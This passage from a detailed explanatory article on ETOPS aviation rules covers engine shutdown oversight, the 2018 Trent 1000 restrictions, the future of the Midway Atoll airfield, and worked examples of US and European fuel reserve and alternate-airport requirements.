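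The FAA moved more slowly, approving the A350-900 for up to 300 minutes in May 2016. Airbus' *FAA approves A350 XWB for ‘beyond 180 minutes’ ETOPS* (2016) gives the equivalent distance as 2,000 nautical miles. Airbus expected a 370-minute approval later that year. At the same speed, 370 minutes would cover about 2,470 nautical miles.

Airbus originally applied for 420 minutes. Australian Aviation's *Airbus highlights A350's ETOPS abilities* (2015) reported that the company dropped the request because 370 minutes already allowed almost unrestricted flights between any two cities. This probably explains why the limit has stopped rising. As of 2026, 370 minutes still appears to be the longest option on any twin-engine aircraft. US law sets no maximum for approvals beyond 240 minutes, so the limit depends on the aircraft's capability and the FAA's choice of routes.

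### When the shutdown rate rises

Monitoring of the engines continues after approval. US law requires the makers of both the aircraft and its engines to report every month on the reliability of the world fleet. A training document by ARSA (2024), a trade association for aircraft repair stations, reproduces the rule. The FAA may accept quarterly reports if the shutdown rate has stayed within the limit for long enough. Each airline also investigates its own shutdowns.

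If the world fleet's rate goes above the limit, the FAA asks the manufacturers what they are doing to bring it down. If it finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct the problem. A directive can withdraw ETOPS approval or require repairs. The FAA can also treat a high rate as unsafe in itself, even if none of the individual causes would justify a directive.

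But a high shutdown rate does not automatically reduce an airline's diversion limit. The FAA's 2003 proposal included a paragraph on what it would do if the fleet exceeded its rate, but the agency dropped it from the final rule because it already had the power to act. The FAA promised not to revoke an airline's approval solely because of a high rate. The airline must first investigate and report its corrective action, and the FAA considers going further only if there are more shutdowns. If it finds a common cause or a wider problem with the airline's ETOPS programme, it may shorten the limit or revoke the approval.

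The main reason for this caution is that one shutdown can distort a small fleet's average, as it did with the early A320s. The FAA gave the example of ten twins that each fly 10 hours a day. They accumulate 73,000 engine-hours a year, so a single shutdown gives a rate of 0.014 and keeps the airline above 0.01 for 12 months. A fleet of 100 such aircraft could have seven shutdowns a year and stay below 0.01.

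If the engines' true rate is 0.005, half the limit, the ten-aircraft airline still has a 31 percent chance of exceeding 0.01 in a given year, compared with about 3 percent for the airline with 100 aircraft. If the true rate is 0.02, twice the limit, the small airline has a 23 percent chance of having no shutdowns. An automatic penalty would therefore often punish good small airlines and miss bad ones.

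The argument is much weaker for the world fleet, which usually has enough engine-hours to give a meaningful average, but the FAA kept its discretion there too. An aircraft with a rate above the limit would not normally get approval, but one that already has approval can keep it while the manufacturer looks for a solution.

### The Trent 1000

In April 2018 the FAA cut the diversion limit for Boeing 787s powered by the Package C version of the Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engine. Over the previous year, several of these engines had failed because of damaged blades and seals, and inspectors had found cracked blades in many others.

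Rolls-Royce then discovered that at high thrust, in certain temperatures and at certain altitudes, the airflow made one row of compressor blades vibrate at their natural frequency, gradually weakening them until they could break. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), this made a long diversion especially dangerous because the surviving engine could run at maximum continuous thrust for hours in the conditions that damaged the blades. If its blades were already cracked, the engine was even more likely to fail.

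The standard calculation assumes that after one engine fails, the other fails at a higher but known rate. Here the first failure could lead to the second, because the remaining engine had to run at high thrust for hours. Failure rates averaged over normal cruise could not show how likely this was, because crews rarely run an engine that hard for that long.

The directive took effect on 17 April without prior public comment and gave airlines three days to change their flight manuals. AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018) reported that it cut the limit from 330 minutes to 140. A circle with the smaller radius covers less than a fifth of the area. An airline approved for only 180 minutes would have lost much less area.

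By EASA's formula, a 140-minute limit carries about half the risk of a 330-minute limit on a 20-hour flight. Cutting the limit from 330 to 140 minutes would therefore, on its own, offset only a doubling of the surviving engine's failure rate, although it may have helped more because the damage built up over time. The FAA published no failure rate with the directive, so outsiders cannot check whether 140 minutes was short enough.

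The FAA also limited how hard the surviving engine would have to work. It banned ETOPS flights with three of the engine's thrust ratings and set maximum weights for the others, since a lighter aircraft needs less thrust to stay level. These are the limits in the revised directive of 26 April for one version, the 787-9 with Trent 1000-AE2 engines:

| Temperature compared with standard | Maximum weight, no icing forecast | Maximum weight, icing forecast |
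|---|---|---|
| Standard or colder | 499,000 lb | 425,900 lb |
| 10°C warmer | 497,400 lb | 417,000 lb |
| 15°C warmer | 477,500 lb | 396,300 lb |
| 20°C warmer | 453,000 lb | 367,300 lb |
| 25°C warmer | 422,000 lb | 338,200 lb |
| More than 25°C warmer | No ETOPS | No ETOPS |

The limits applied where the aircraft entered the ETOPS part of the route and at the midpoints in flying time between alternates. If the planned weight was too high, the airline had to reduce the take-off weight, which could mean carrying fewer passengers or less cargo. Forecast icing lowered the limit by at least 73,000 pounds (33 tonnes).

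The FAA revised the directive because Boeing corrected some of the figures within days. For example, the first directive had allowed the aircraft in the table 428,400 pounds at 25°C above standard with no icing, 6,400 pounds more than the second. The FAA judged the original limits safe enough to use in the meantime. Waiting for the corrected figures would have left airlines flying under the old 330-minute limit.

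It also relaxed the restriction almost at once for some aircraft. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2018) explains that, from 19 April, a 787 could return to unrestricted ETOPS if both engines had new or refurbished blades. The exemption lasted until the engines had completed 300 flights, or five months at two flights a day. This fitted the directive's reasoning, since new blades had not yet built up fatigue damage.

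The number of aircraft affected is less clear. The FAA counted about 262 worldwide, 14 of them registered in the United States. AIN reported 380 Package C engines in service, which is enough for only 190 aircraft with two each. Both figures could be right if many aircraft had only one affected engine, or the two counts may have used different definitions.

Regulators soon acted on other versions of the engine. In June 2018 EASA ordered inspections of Package B engines, 166 of which were on active aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *EASA widens Trent 1000 inspections to Package B units* (2018). In January 2019 the FAA (2019) also limited ETOPS for 787-8s with Trent 1000-A engines.

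### The 787's batteries

Five years earlier, regulators had grounded the whole 787 fleet because of battery failures, not engine reliability. On 7 January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire on a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, a battery failure on an All Nippon Airways 787 filled part of the aircraft with smoke, and the crew made an emergency landing at Takamatsu, Japan. The FAA grounded US-registered 787s that day, and other regulators followed.

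Neither battery failure would have counted as an engine shutdown, so the 787 could have had no shutdowns and still been unsafe. A shorter diversion limit would have been a poor remedy, because a battery fire can endanger an aircraft even close to an airport. Airlines resumed flights that spring after Boeing changed the batteries and enclosed them in steel boxes that could contain a fire and vent the smoke outside.

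The failures also showed that safety estimates for new equipment can be very inaccurate. The US National Transportation Safety Board later reported that Boeing had expected a battery cell to release hot gas about once in 10 million flight hours, but this happened twice before the fleet had flown 52,000 hours.

### Is it as easy to shorten a limit as to extend it?

The legal process for reducing a limit is much faster than the one for extending it. The airlines requested the 207-minute limit in February 1999, and it took effect in March 2000. The regulations that allowed longer limits took almost seven more years. By contrast, the Trent 1000 restriction took effect on the day the FAA published it.

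Regulators were also willing to act against a widely used aircraft. Package C engines powered about a quarter of all 787s, and the 2013 grounding affected every 787. In both cases, though, regulators were responding to a specific and alarming fault. A cut to the diversion limit would be harder to justify after a gradual rise in shutdowns with several unrelated causes, and the FAA has given itself the most discretion to wait in that situation.

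The costs would make such a decision harder still. The FAA estimated that the Trent 1000 directive would cost US airlines $1,190 in total, or $85 for each of 14 aircraft, but this covered only an hour's work to update each flight manual, not longer routes, lighter loads or cancelled flights. Most of those costs fell on foreign airlines, including Air New Zealand, which depends on long ocean routes. An airline that has built its schedule around a 330-minute limit stands to lose much more from a cut than it did from waiting for approval.

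## What must be ready for an en-route diversion to succeed?

An approved diversion time limits how far an aircraft may be from the nearest airport, but it doesn't ensure that the aircraft can land there. The aircraft's systems must keep working for the whole diversion, it must carry enough fuel for a slow flight at low altitude, and the airport must be open when it arrives.

### Electricity and ice

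Because the FAA requires three independent generators, an engine failure usually leaves two, one on the other engine and one on the auxiliary power unit (APU). Crews usually leave the APU off in cruise, so it may have to start in air that is often colder than −50°C. If an aircraft's approval depends on the APU, the FAA's 2008 guidance calls for the airline to test it in flight. The crew tries to start it after at least two hours in the cold, normally just before descending. The airline must spread the tests across its fleet, and should look for a common cause of the failures if the success rate over 12 months drops below 95 percent.

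A small airline's tests could fail to reveal that its auxiliary power units (APUs) start less reliably than the standard requires. If the APUs started 90 percent of the time and crews made 40 attempts in a year, there would be a 22 percent chance of two or fewer failures, which would meet the standard. Crews also don't have to connect the generator during the test, so a successful start shows that the APU runs, but not that it can carry the electrical load.

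Ice was one of Helms's main worries in 1983. EASA treats anti-icing equipment as essential for ETOPS on any twin that would descend into icing conditions after an engine failure. An engine can work well enough in normal cruise but be too worn to power this equipment when it is the only one running, so the FAA wants airlines to analyse engine data at least every five days. This monitoring is meant to ensure that the engine can meet the extra electrical and anti-icing demands of a long, high-power diversion without overheating.

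The crew must also be able to keep flying the aircraft for the whole diversion. EASA's list of significant systems includes any whose failure would make the controls exhausting to move for that long, or force pilots to keep shifting fuel between tanks to balance the aircraft. It also includes cabin heating and cooling, since extreme temperatures could incapacitate people.

### Cargo fires and headwinds

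Cargo fire suppression is the most important time-limited system because the gas can hold down a fire without putting it out, and the fire may grow again when the gas runs out. Oxygen can be another time-limited system if the length of a diversion depends on it.

For diversion limits of up to 180 minutes, and for the 207-minute extension in the North Pacific, the FAA ignores wind when it checks these systems. The airline divides the distance to the alternate by the one-engine cruise speed in still air, then adds the usual 15-minute margin, so a 180-minute diversion needs 195 minutes of fire suppression.

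This calculation includes a hidden allowance for wind, because a cargo fire normally leaves both engines running and the aircraft can fly faster than the calculation assumes. At the A330 speeds used earlier, 180 minutes on one engine covers 1,260 nautical miles. With both engines at 470 knots, the same distance takes 161 minutes in still air and 180 minutes against a 50-knot headwind. A headwind of about 82 knots would use up the whole 195 minutes, and winter winds over the North Pacific can be stronger than that.

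Wind matters less if there are airports both ahead and behind. The equal-time point is the place where both are the same flying time away. Los Angeles and Hilo are 2,120 nautical miles apart, so in still air an aircraft flying on one engine at 420 knots reaches this point halfway, 151 minutes from each. A 50-knot headwind on the way to Hilo moves the point 126 nautical miles closer to Hilo, but both airports are still 151 minutes away because the aircraft loses 50 knots by flying on and gains 50 knots by turning back.

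A steady wind along the route therefore does not lengthen the worst diversion between two such airports. It can lengthen the diversion when the only alternate is off to one side, or when bad weather has closed the downwind airport. Simpson and Ausrotas's criticism of still-air limits applies most strongly in those cases.

Beyond 180 minutes, where forecast wind and temperature count, the airline checks fire suppression at the normal speed and altitude with both engines running, and other time-limited systems at the speed and altitude for one engine. The 15-minute margin applies to both. At the same A330 speeds, a 240-minute limit gives a distance of 1,680 nautical miles. These are the system times needed to cover it, if the wind is the same at both altitudes:

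| Headwind | Fire suppression | Other time-limited systems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 229 minutes | 255 minutes |
| 50 knots | 255 minutes | 287 minutes |
| 100 knots | 287 minutes | 330 minutes |

The fire-suppression method used for diversion limits up to 180 minutes would require 255 minutes of protection here, whatever the wind. The newer method requires less on calm days and more when the headwind exceeds 50 knots. An aircraft with 255 minutes of suppression could therefore fly this route in light winds but would need a different route or alternate in strong headwinds. Airlines may have to repeat the planning for each season, and they check the plan against the actual forecast before each flight.

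### The forecast at the airport

Pilots making an instrument approach descend to a set height, often 200 feet above the runway, and must climb away if they can't see the runway or its lights by then. How much better than this minimum the FAA wants the forecast for an ETOPS alternate to be depends on the airport's landing aids:

| Approaches available | Lowest cloud ceiling | Lowest visibility |
|---|---|---|
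| One ordinary approach | Normal minimum height plus 400 feet | Normal minimum plus 1 mile |
| Two or more, to different runways | Higher of the two minimum heights plus 200 feet | Higher of the two minimums plus half a mile |
| Category II instrument landing system | 300 feet | Three quarters of a mile |
| Category III instrument landing system | 200 feet | Half a mile |

Planners can use an airport whose only approach has minimums of 200 feet and half a mile as an ETOPS alternate only if the forecast ceiling is at least 600 feet and the forecast visibility is at least a mile and a half. Category II and III systems guide aircraft down in much worse weather, so they allow a lower forecast ceiling and visibility. This helps only if the aircraft can still fly such an approach after the failure that caused the diversion.

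The forecast for an alternate airport must stay good enough from the earliest time the aircraft might land there to the latest. For example, a flight might leave at noon and rely on one alternate from 3 p.m. to 6 p.m. If the airport is two and a half hours away at the start of that period and three hours away at the end, the forecast must be good enough from 5:30 p.m. to 9 p.m. A late departure shifts this window, so an airport that was acceptable for the original departure may no longer qualify.

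The forecast wind, including gusts, must also be within the limits for the approach, and the runway must be long enough to land on in its expected surface condition.

The standard is weaker for weather forecast only as possible. Planners may ignore temporary conditions, or those with a 40 percent probability, unless they would prevent a landing. They may ignore a 30 percent chance of fog even if the fog would close the airport. The risk is small because few flights need to divert. The early 767s had one reported event in the ETOPS portion every 2,200 flights. At that rate, a flight relying on an airport with a 30 percent chance of fog would have roughly a 1 in 7,000 chance of needing to divert and finding it closed, if fog and the need to divert are independent. Crews often have other airports available, but the most remote routes may have only one.

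### Firefighters and stranded passengers

ICAO grades airport firefighting from category 1 to 10, mainly by the length of aircraft it can protect. An ETOPS alternate needs only category 4, which is meant for aircraft shorter than 24 metres. A Boeing 787-9 is about 63 metres long and would normally need category 9. For diversion limits beyond 180 minutes, the aircraft must also stay within its authorised diversion time of an airport with at least category 7, although the named alternate can still have category 4.

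The FAA accepts firefighters from a nearby town if they can respond within 30 minutes and can be called while the aircraft is on its way. They must be ready when it lands. A long diversion gives them plenty of warning, so this is a sensible way to cover an airport with almost no traffic. But the pilots must be able to get a message through. Beyond 180 minutes, airlines normally need satellite voice communications so that the pilots can speak directly to their dispatcher and air traffic control.

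A remote airport may have nowhere for several hundred people to sleep. For limits beyond 180 minutes and for polar flights, an airline must therefore have a passenger recovery plan for each diversion airport. It must identify buildings at or near the airport that can shelter people and meet their needs until they can leave. The FAA does not require a specific recovery plan for every ETOPS alternate on shorter limits, although a small island 170 minutes away may also have too few beds.

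### Checking again before the ETOPS portion

The flight may take hours to reach the ETOPS entry point, where the ETOPS portion begins. Before the aircraft passes it, the airline must recheck the runways and services at each ETOPS alternate, and the weather there for the whole arrival window. For this check, the forecast only has to meet the ordinary landing minimum. If an airport no longer qualifies, the airline must choose another within the authorised diversion time before the flight can continue.

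If an alternate closes after the aircraft has passed the entry point, the crew don't have to turn back. The captain decides with the dispatcher whether to return, choose another airport or carry on. Turning back isn't always safer, because an aircraft close to the far side of an ocean might spend longer over water by returning, and both engines may be working perfectly. But this discretion allows a flight to continue for a time with no usable alternate within its authorised limit.

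After an engine failure, the captain of a twin must land at the nearest suitable airport, taking account of the weather, the runway, the terrain and the condition of the aircraft. The FAA lists three reasons that do not justify flying past it: having enough fuel to go farther, finding better accommodation for passengers, and reaching a place with mechanics and spare parts. An airline might prefer to fly on, since repairing an engine on a remote island is slow and expensive.

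### Midway Atoll

Midway Atoll is about 1,300 miles northwest of Honolulu. It has no scheduled flights, and its roughly 40 residents all work at its national wildlife refuge. Airlines nevertheless include its airport in ETOPS planning for about 44,000 flights a year, according to ABC News' *Flyers worldwide may see higher prices if this remote airport is closed* (2026).

Midway's facilities are basic. The airport directory entry reproduced in iFlightPlanner's *Midway Atoll* (2026) lists one runway 7,800 feet (2,380 m) long and no working control tower. The firefighting service is in the lowest of the FAA's five classes for certificated airports, meant for aircraft shorter than 90 feet. Staff are on duty from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. local time, but the entry also gives satellite phone numbers. It lists birds as a hazard at all times. From November to June there are so many birds that flights with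 advance approval may use the airport only in darkness, but an airliner diverting on one engine can't choose when it arrives.

The US Navy controlled Midway until the mid-1990s, when the government made it a wildlife refuge and gave it to the Fish and Wildlife Service. *FAA Ponders Fate of Remote Pacific Island Airfield* (Epstein, 2026) calls Midway's airport unique among certificated airports because a US government department owns and runs it without sharing it with the military. Its owner must therefore protect wildlife, while airlines that rarely land there get most of the benefit of the runway.

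This arrangement has caused trouble before. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Midway Atoll Airfield to Remain Open through January* (2004) reports that in January 2004 the Department of the Interior found only enough money to keep the airfield open until the end of the month. The FAA, the Coast Guard and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration supported the effort to keep it open.

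In July 2026, the FAA's *Request for Comments on Midway Atoll Airport/Henderson Airfield (MDY)* warned that the airport would need major investment within three to five years to keep its certification and remain an ETOPS alternate. The agency asked what would happen if airlines could no longer use it.

Walsh (2026) reports in *Airlines Seek to Preserve Midway Atoll Airport for Pacific Operations* that the work at Midway, which includes repairing the runway and seawall, would cost more than $100 million. The FAA gives Midway $2.5 million a year and the Fish and Wildlife Service gives $2.6 million, so the work would cost about 20 times the current annual budget.

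As Qantas prepared for ultra-long-range flights, it joined ZIPAIR and WestJet in asking the FAA to keep the Midway airport, according to ch-aviation's *Qantas joins carriers backing Midway ETOPS ahead of ULR ops*. Walsh reports that Qantas expected to need more fuel on some flights without Midway, leaving less capacity for passengers and cargo. United uses Midway in planning more than 8,000 flights a year and estimated that losing it could cost the company over $21.75 million.

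At least 11 commercial and military aircraft diverted to Midway between 2003 and 2021, or about one every 21 months. Airlines for America, which lobbies for US carriers, correctly argued that this number alone should not determine the airport's value, because an alternate shortens routes even when nobody lands there. Much of Midway's value is therefore commercial. If the airport closed, the rules would still require an alternate for every ETOPS flight, so airlines would have to take longer routes or carry more fuel.

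Losing Midway would also reduce safety somewhat, because it matters most when other airports are unavailable. Alaska Airlines uses it on flights between Seattle and Asia when volcanic ash or rocket launches rule out other alternates. The possible replacements in Guam and the Marshall Islands are in an area with tropical cyclones. United can no longer use airports in eastern Russia, which were part of the network when the FAA considered the 207-minute limit in 2000.

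The cost looks modest when spread over the flights that benefit. The current $5.1 million budget is about $116 for each of the 44,000 flights. Spreading $100 million of repairs over 20 years, without interest, would add about $114 per flight. If United's $21.75 million estimate is an annual cost, that is roughly $2,700 for each of its 8,000 flights. United has an interest in a high estimate, but even a much lower one would make the repairs worthwhile. The harder problem is deciding who should pay, because the airport's landing fee raises nothing from the thousands of flights that need the airport to be available but don't land there.

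The FAA stressed that it was not proposing to close Midway. The comment period closed on 22 September, and the agency had not announced a decision by the end of that month.

### Which emergency needs the most fuel?

Section 121.646(b) of the US federal aviation regulations sets the ETOPS fuel requirement, which is added to the ordinary reserves that every flight carries. Planners compare the fuel needed after an engine failure, a loss of cabin pressure, and both together at the worst point on the route. They assume the approved one-engine speed whenever an engine has failed, and a height of about 10,000 feet whenever the cabin has lost pressure.

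The emergency that needs the most fuel, called the critical fuel scenario, combines an engine shutdown with a loss of cabin pressure. A single cause can produce both, because an engine that bursts can throw debris through the cabin wall. If the two events were independent, the chance of both happening on a 10-hour flight would be about one in a billion, based on the cruise shutdown rate from EASA's example and the FAA's higher estimate for losing cabin pressure.

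Suppose the alternate is 1,260 nautical miles from the worst point, the full 180-minute distance at 420 knots, and the forecast headwind is 40 knots at every altitude. The speeds and fuel flows below are assumptions for a large twin, not data for a particular aircraft. The same indicated airspeed gives a lower true airspeed in denser air, so on one engine the aircraft flies more slowly at 10,000 feet than it would higher up.

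| | Engine failure | Loss of pressure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed through the air | 420 knots | 340 knots | 360 knots |
| Ground speed at a 40-knot headwind | 380 knots | 300 knots | 320 knots |
| Fuel burned per hour | 5,400 kg | 6,000 kg | 6,800 kg |
| Time to the alternate | 3 h 19 min | 4 h 12 min | 3 h 56 min |
| Fuel to the alternate | 17,910 kg | 25,200 kg | 26,780 kg |

The fuel requirement is set by an engine failure combined with a loss of pressure, which needs the most fuel here. It needs about 8,900 kg more than an engine failure alone, but only about 1,600 kg more than a loss of pressure alone, so most of the extra fuel comes from flying low. The loss of pressure alone could need more fuel than the combination on another aircraft, or if the airline chose a slower one-engine speed. One engine working hard is often more efficient than two throttled back, but the approved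 one-engine speed may be faster than the most economical speed at that height.

These times also show that the 180-minute limit is a poor guide to how long an actual diversion will take. An aircraft that loses cabin pressure at the edge of its permitted area could take more than four hours to land. In 2003, United Flight 842 flew for about three hours on one engine over the Pacific, and it did not have to fly as low as an aircraft that has lost cabin pressure.

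### Adding the allowances

The FAA then requires several additions, shown here for the combined emergency.

Planners increase the forecast headwind by 5 percent, from 40 knots to 42, which adds only about 170 kg of fuel. An airline that doesn't use a wind forecast the FAA accepts must instead add 5 percent of the fuel, about 1,340 kg. The smaller allowance depends heavily on a good forecast, because a headwind of 60 knots instead of 40 would add about 1,800 kg.

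**Icing.** Planners calculate two fuel amounts for forecast icing and include the larger. The first covers anti-icing and the drag from ice on the aircraft for a tenth of the time icing is forecast. The second covers anti-icing alone for the whole time. For example, if icing is forecast for two hours, anti-icing burns an extra 250 kg an hour, and ice raises fuel consumption by 15 percent, the first amount is about 250 kg and the second is 500 kg. The plan therefore includes 500 kg.

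The aircraft must carry enough fuel to circle at 1,500 feet above the airport for 15 minutes, then make an approach and land. At 4,800 kg an hour, circling burns 1,200 kg. The approach and landing burn another 400 kg, for a total of 1,600 kg.

The total is now about 29,040 kg. If the airline has no programme for tracking how much more fuel its aircraft burn as they age, it must add another 5 percent, bringing the total to about 30,490 kg. It must also include fuel for the APU if the aircraft needs it for power. This example assumes that neither addition is required.

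### When the flight needs extra fuel

Early in a long flight, the aircraft usually has more than enough fuel to divert because it still carries the fuel to reach its destination. Later it has burned most of that fuel, but the nearest airport may be just as far away. The fuel margin is therefore often smallest at the last equal-time point on the route.

Suppose the aircraft has 6,000 kg of ordinary reserves and normally burns 5,600 kg an hour at 470 knots. If the destination is also 1,260 nautical miles away, the aircraft needs about 16,400 kg to get there against the same headwind. With reserves, it would have 22,400 kg at the critical point, about 6,600 kg less than the diversion requires. The airline must load the difference, plus the fuel to carry it to the critical point. The 6,600 kg alone weighs as much as 66 passengers with their luggage, at 100 kg each.

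If the destination were 2,600 nautical miles away, the aircraft would already have nearly 40,000 kg on board and need nothing extra. With these figures, the critical fuel scenario requires extra fuel only when the destination is less than about 1,770 nautical miles from the critical point.

Losing an alternate such as Midway can therefore reduce the payload even on flights that never divert. In this example, every additional 100 nautical miles to the alternate raises the fuel needed at the critical point by about 2,100 kg. If the aircraft is already at its maximum take-off weight, the airline has to leave passengers or cargo behind or find another route.

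A diversion also depends on the fuel still being in the tanks when the crew need it, so the FAA wants pilots trained to track fuel during the flight and cross-check the gauges independently. Its 2007 rule also added a low-fuel warning to the standards for new ETOPS designs, but existing twins could keep flying ETOPS of up to 180 minutes without one.

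## How much spare fuel must a flight carry, and when does it need a second destination?

The ETOPS fuel requirement applies only to flights that go far from an airport. Every airline flight, even a one-hour flight over land, must carry reserve fuel in case it burns more than planned or cannot land at its destination.

### The parts of a fuel load

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/1296* (2021), which has applied since October 2022, divides the load into eight parts:

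- Taxi fuel is what the aircraft should need before take-off.
- Trip fuel takes it from take-off to landing at the destination.
- Contingency fuel covers unforeseen consumption, for example when air traffic control keeps the aircraft below its planned altitude.
- Destination alternate fuel takes it from the destination to the destination alternate.
- Final reserve fuel keeps a jet in the air for 30 minutes at holding speed, 1,500 feet above the airport.
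- Additional fuel covers the critical fuel scenario if the other reserves are too small for it.
- Extra fuel covers delays that the planners expect.
- Discretionary fuel is whatever the captain chooses to add.

If aircraft usually circle for 20 minutes before landing at a busy airport in the evening, planners should load extra fuel for that delay and keep the contingency fuel for unexpected events. EASA's *Draft Fuel Implementation Manual* (2025), which is non-binding guidance, discourages airlines from routinely burning contingency fuel while taxiing. Airlines also may not use it to make up for a late increase in payload.

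### One flight under three rules

The June 2026 eCFR text of *§ 121.639 Fuel supply* requires a US domestic jet flight to carry enough fuel to reach its destination, then the most distant alternate if the flight needs one, and then to fly for 45 minutes at normal cruising consumption. US rules require no separate contingency fuel, but planners must allow for forecast weather, expected traffic delays and a possible missed approach.

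For most international jet flights, the US rule *§ 121.645 Fuel supply* (eCFR, August 2026 text) requires enough fuel to complete the trip, fly for another 10 percent of the trip time, reach the most distant alternate and hold for 30 minutes. Europe's basic rule sets contingency fuel at 5 percent of trip fuel or five minutes of holding, whichever is more.

Suppose a large twin-engine airplane makes a five-hour flight. It burns 5,600 kg an hour in cruise and 4,800 kg an hour while holding, as in the earlier ETOPS example, and needs 4,000 kg to reach its alternate.

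| Fuel | US domestic | US international | European basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 300 kg | 300 kg | 300 kg |
| Trip | 28,000 kg | 28,000 kg | 28,000 kg |
| Contingency | None | 2,800 kg | 1,400 kg |
| Destination alternate | 4,000 kg | 4,000 kg | 4,000 kg |
| Final reserve | 4,200 kg | 2,400 kg | 2,400 kg |
| Total | 36,500 kg | 37,500 kg | 36,100 kg |

The totals are within 4 percent of each other. On a ten-hour flight, the US international rule would require 5,600 kg of contingency fuel and the European one 2,800 kg. The 2,800 kg difference weighs as much as 28 passengers with their luggage. If an aircraft burns fuel equal to 3 percent of any added weight each hour, it would burn more than 800 kg to carry that difference for ten hours.

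The FAA can authorise smaller reserves for a particular airline. One long-standing authorisation applies the 10 percent reserve only to the part of the route where the crew cannot reliably fix the aircraft's position at least once an hour, and sets the final reserve at 45 minutes of cruise. Satellite navigation has made that part of the route very short or removed it.

### Minimum fuel and mayday fuel

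The US fuel rules apply at dispatch and take-off and do not specify how much fuel must remain at landing. European law, following ICAO's standards, also protects the final reserve in flight. It defines a safe landing as one at an adequate airport, within normal procedures and weather limits, with the final reserve still in the tanks, so even a smooth landing with 25 minutes of fuel left does not count as safe.

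Crews must check their fuel at least once an hour. If a check shows that they may reach the destination without enough fuel to fly on to the alternate and land with the final reserve intact, they must ask a reliable source, such as air traffic control, how long a delay to expect. If fuel then becomes a concern, they report it with one of two standard radio calls.

Suppose the aircraft in the example has used all its contingency fuel when controllers tell it to hold near the destination. It has 6,800 kg left:

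1. The approach and landing need 400 kg, the alternate 4,000 kg and the final reserve 2,400 kg. Holding burns 80 kg a minute, so the crew can wait five minutes and still divert with the final reserve intact.
2. If they are reasonably certain of landing at the destination, they can commit to it and use the alternate fuel for holding. This gives them 50 minutes in total, but they can no longer reach the alternate with the final reserve intact.
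3. Near the end of the 50 minutes, any further delay would cut into the final reserve. The captain declares "minimum fuel".
4. Controllers then announce another ten minutes of holding. The aircraft would land with 1,600 kg, or 20 minutes of fuel. Unless it can land somewhere closer with 2,400 kg left, the captain must declare "mayday, mayday, mayday, fuel".

Declaring minimum fuel warns controllers but does not entitle the aircraft to land ahead of others. Controllers tell the crew about any further delay they expect and pass the aircraft's fuel state on to the next controller. Declaring mayday fuel signals an emergency, and the captain can then consider landing places an airline could not normally use, such as a closed runway or a military airfield. The captain must declare mayday fuel as soon as the calculation shows that the aircraft would land with less than its final reserve, which could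 be well before it has only 30 minutes of fuel left.

EASA reports many cases in which pilots or controllers misunderstood "minimum fuel", some of them treating it as an emergency. It wants airlines to record "minimum fuel" calls and the fuel left after landing. The requirement followed repeated requests from accident investigators, especially the Spanish investigators who examined a fuel incident at Valencia in 2012.

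### When can a flight go without an alternate?

Fuel for a destination alternate is one of the largest reserves in the example, so leaving it out saves a lot of weight. US and European rules allow this when the destination forecast is good from one hour before to one hour after the expected arrival. The US conditions below come from eCFR's *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules*, current to July 2026.

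| Condition | US domestic | US international | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest flight | No limit | 6 hours | 6 hours, or 4 if replanned in flight |
| Lowest forecast ceiling | 2,000 feet | 2,000 feet, or 1,500 feet above the approach minimum if higher | 2,000 feet, or 500 feet above the circling height if higher |
| Lowest forecast visibility | 3 miles | 3 miles, or 2 miles above the approach minimum if higher | 5 km (3.1 miles) |
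| Runways | No condition | No condition | Two separate runways |
| Added holding fuel | None | None | 15 minutes |

According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, pilots call the domestic test the one-two-three rule because it covers one hour either side of arrival and requires a forecast ceiling of at least 2,000 feet and visibility of at least three miles. The international test is stricter at airports surrounded by high ground. If the lowest approach ends 900 feet above the airport, for example, the forecast ceiling must be at least 2,400 feet. If the crew would have to circle to reach the runway, the ceiling must be at least 1,500 feet above the minimum for circling.

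EASA says the limit is six hours because forecasts are more reliable over shorter periods. The limit falls to four hours for a plan made in flight because crews have less weather information than dispatchers do, though EASA expects this difference to shrink as aircraft become better connected.

The European condition on runways guards against a blocked runway, which weather forecasts cannot predict. If an aircraft bursts its tyres on the only runway, a flight without an alternate may have nowhere to land, even in clear weather. The two runways that the condition requires may cross, provided that an aircraft blocking one would not stop planned landings on the other. An American domestic flight could go to a single-runway airport with no alternate and only its 45-minute fuel reserve. That reserve is enough for a short closure, but removing a damaged airliner can take hours.

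### When is one alternate not enough?

The US domestic rule requires a second alternate when forecasts for both the destination and the first alternate are "marginal". The regulation does not define the word, so the decision depends largely on the dispatcher's judgement. The international rule has no such clause. Under both rules, the aircraft must carry enough fuel for the most distant alternate on its list.

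European law instead requires two safe-landing options when the aircraft reaches its destination. Normally these are the destination and one alternate, or two runways at the destination. If the forecast rules out the destination, the plan needs two alternates. A US airline normally could not dispatch that flight, because US rules require the destination forecast to be at or above the landing minimum.

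A second airport adds little protection if the same problem closes both. Neither set of rules requires a minimum distance between the destination and its alternate, so one bank of fog could cover them. Forecasters would usually predict a fog bank that large, and planners add a margin to the alternate's landing minimums. Under Europe's basic scheme, if the approach to Valencia has minimums of 210 feet and 550 metres, the airport can serve as an alternate only if the forecast cloud ceiling is at least 410 feet and the visibility at least 1,350 metres.

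Jamming of satellite navigation can also rule out both the destination and the alternate. European guidance therefore has the airline plan on a conventional approach, which uses ground-based radio aids, at one or the other. EASA had extended this guidance by March 2025, and every aircraft should now rely on conventional approaches in areas with known jamming or spoofing (false signals). Aircraft that cannot recover satellite navigation after leaving such an area should plan on conventional approaches for the rest of the flight too.

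### Airports with no alternate

Some destinations, such as Easter Island, are so remote that an aircraft could not carry enough fuel to reach them, try to land and then fly to another airport. For these flights, US and European rules do not require an alternate airport, but a jet must arrive with enough fuel for two hours at normal cruising consumption. In Europe, the two hours include the final reserve, and the national authority must approve each isolated airport for each aircraft type.

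The European plan must also include a point of no return, the last place from which the aircraft can still reach another airport with its final reserve intact. The crew may not fly past it unless a fresh check of the weather, traffic and other conditions indicates that they will be able to land at the destination.

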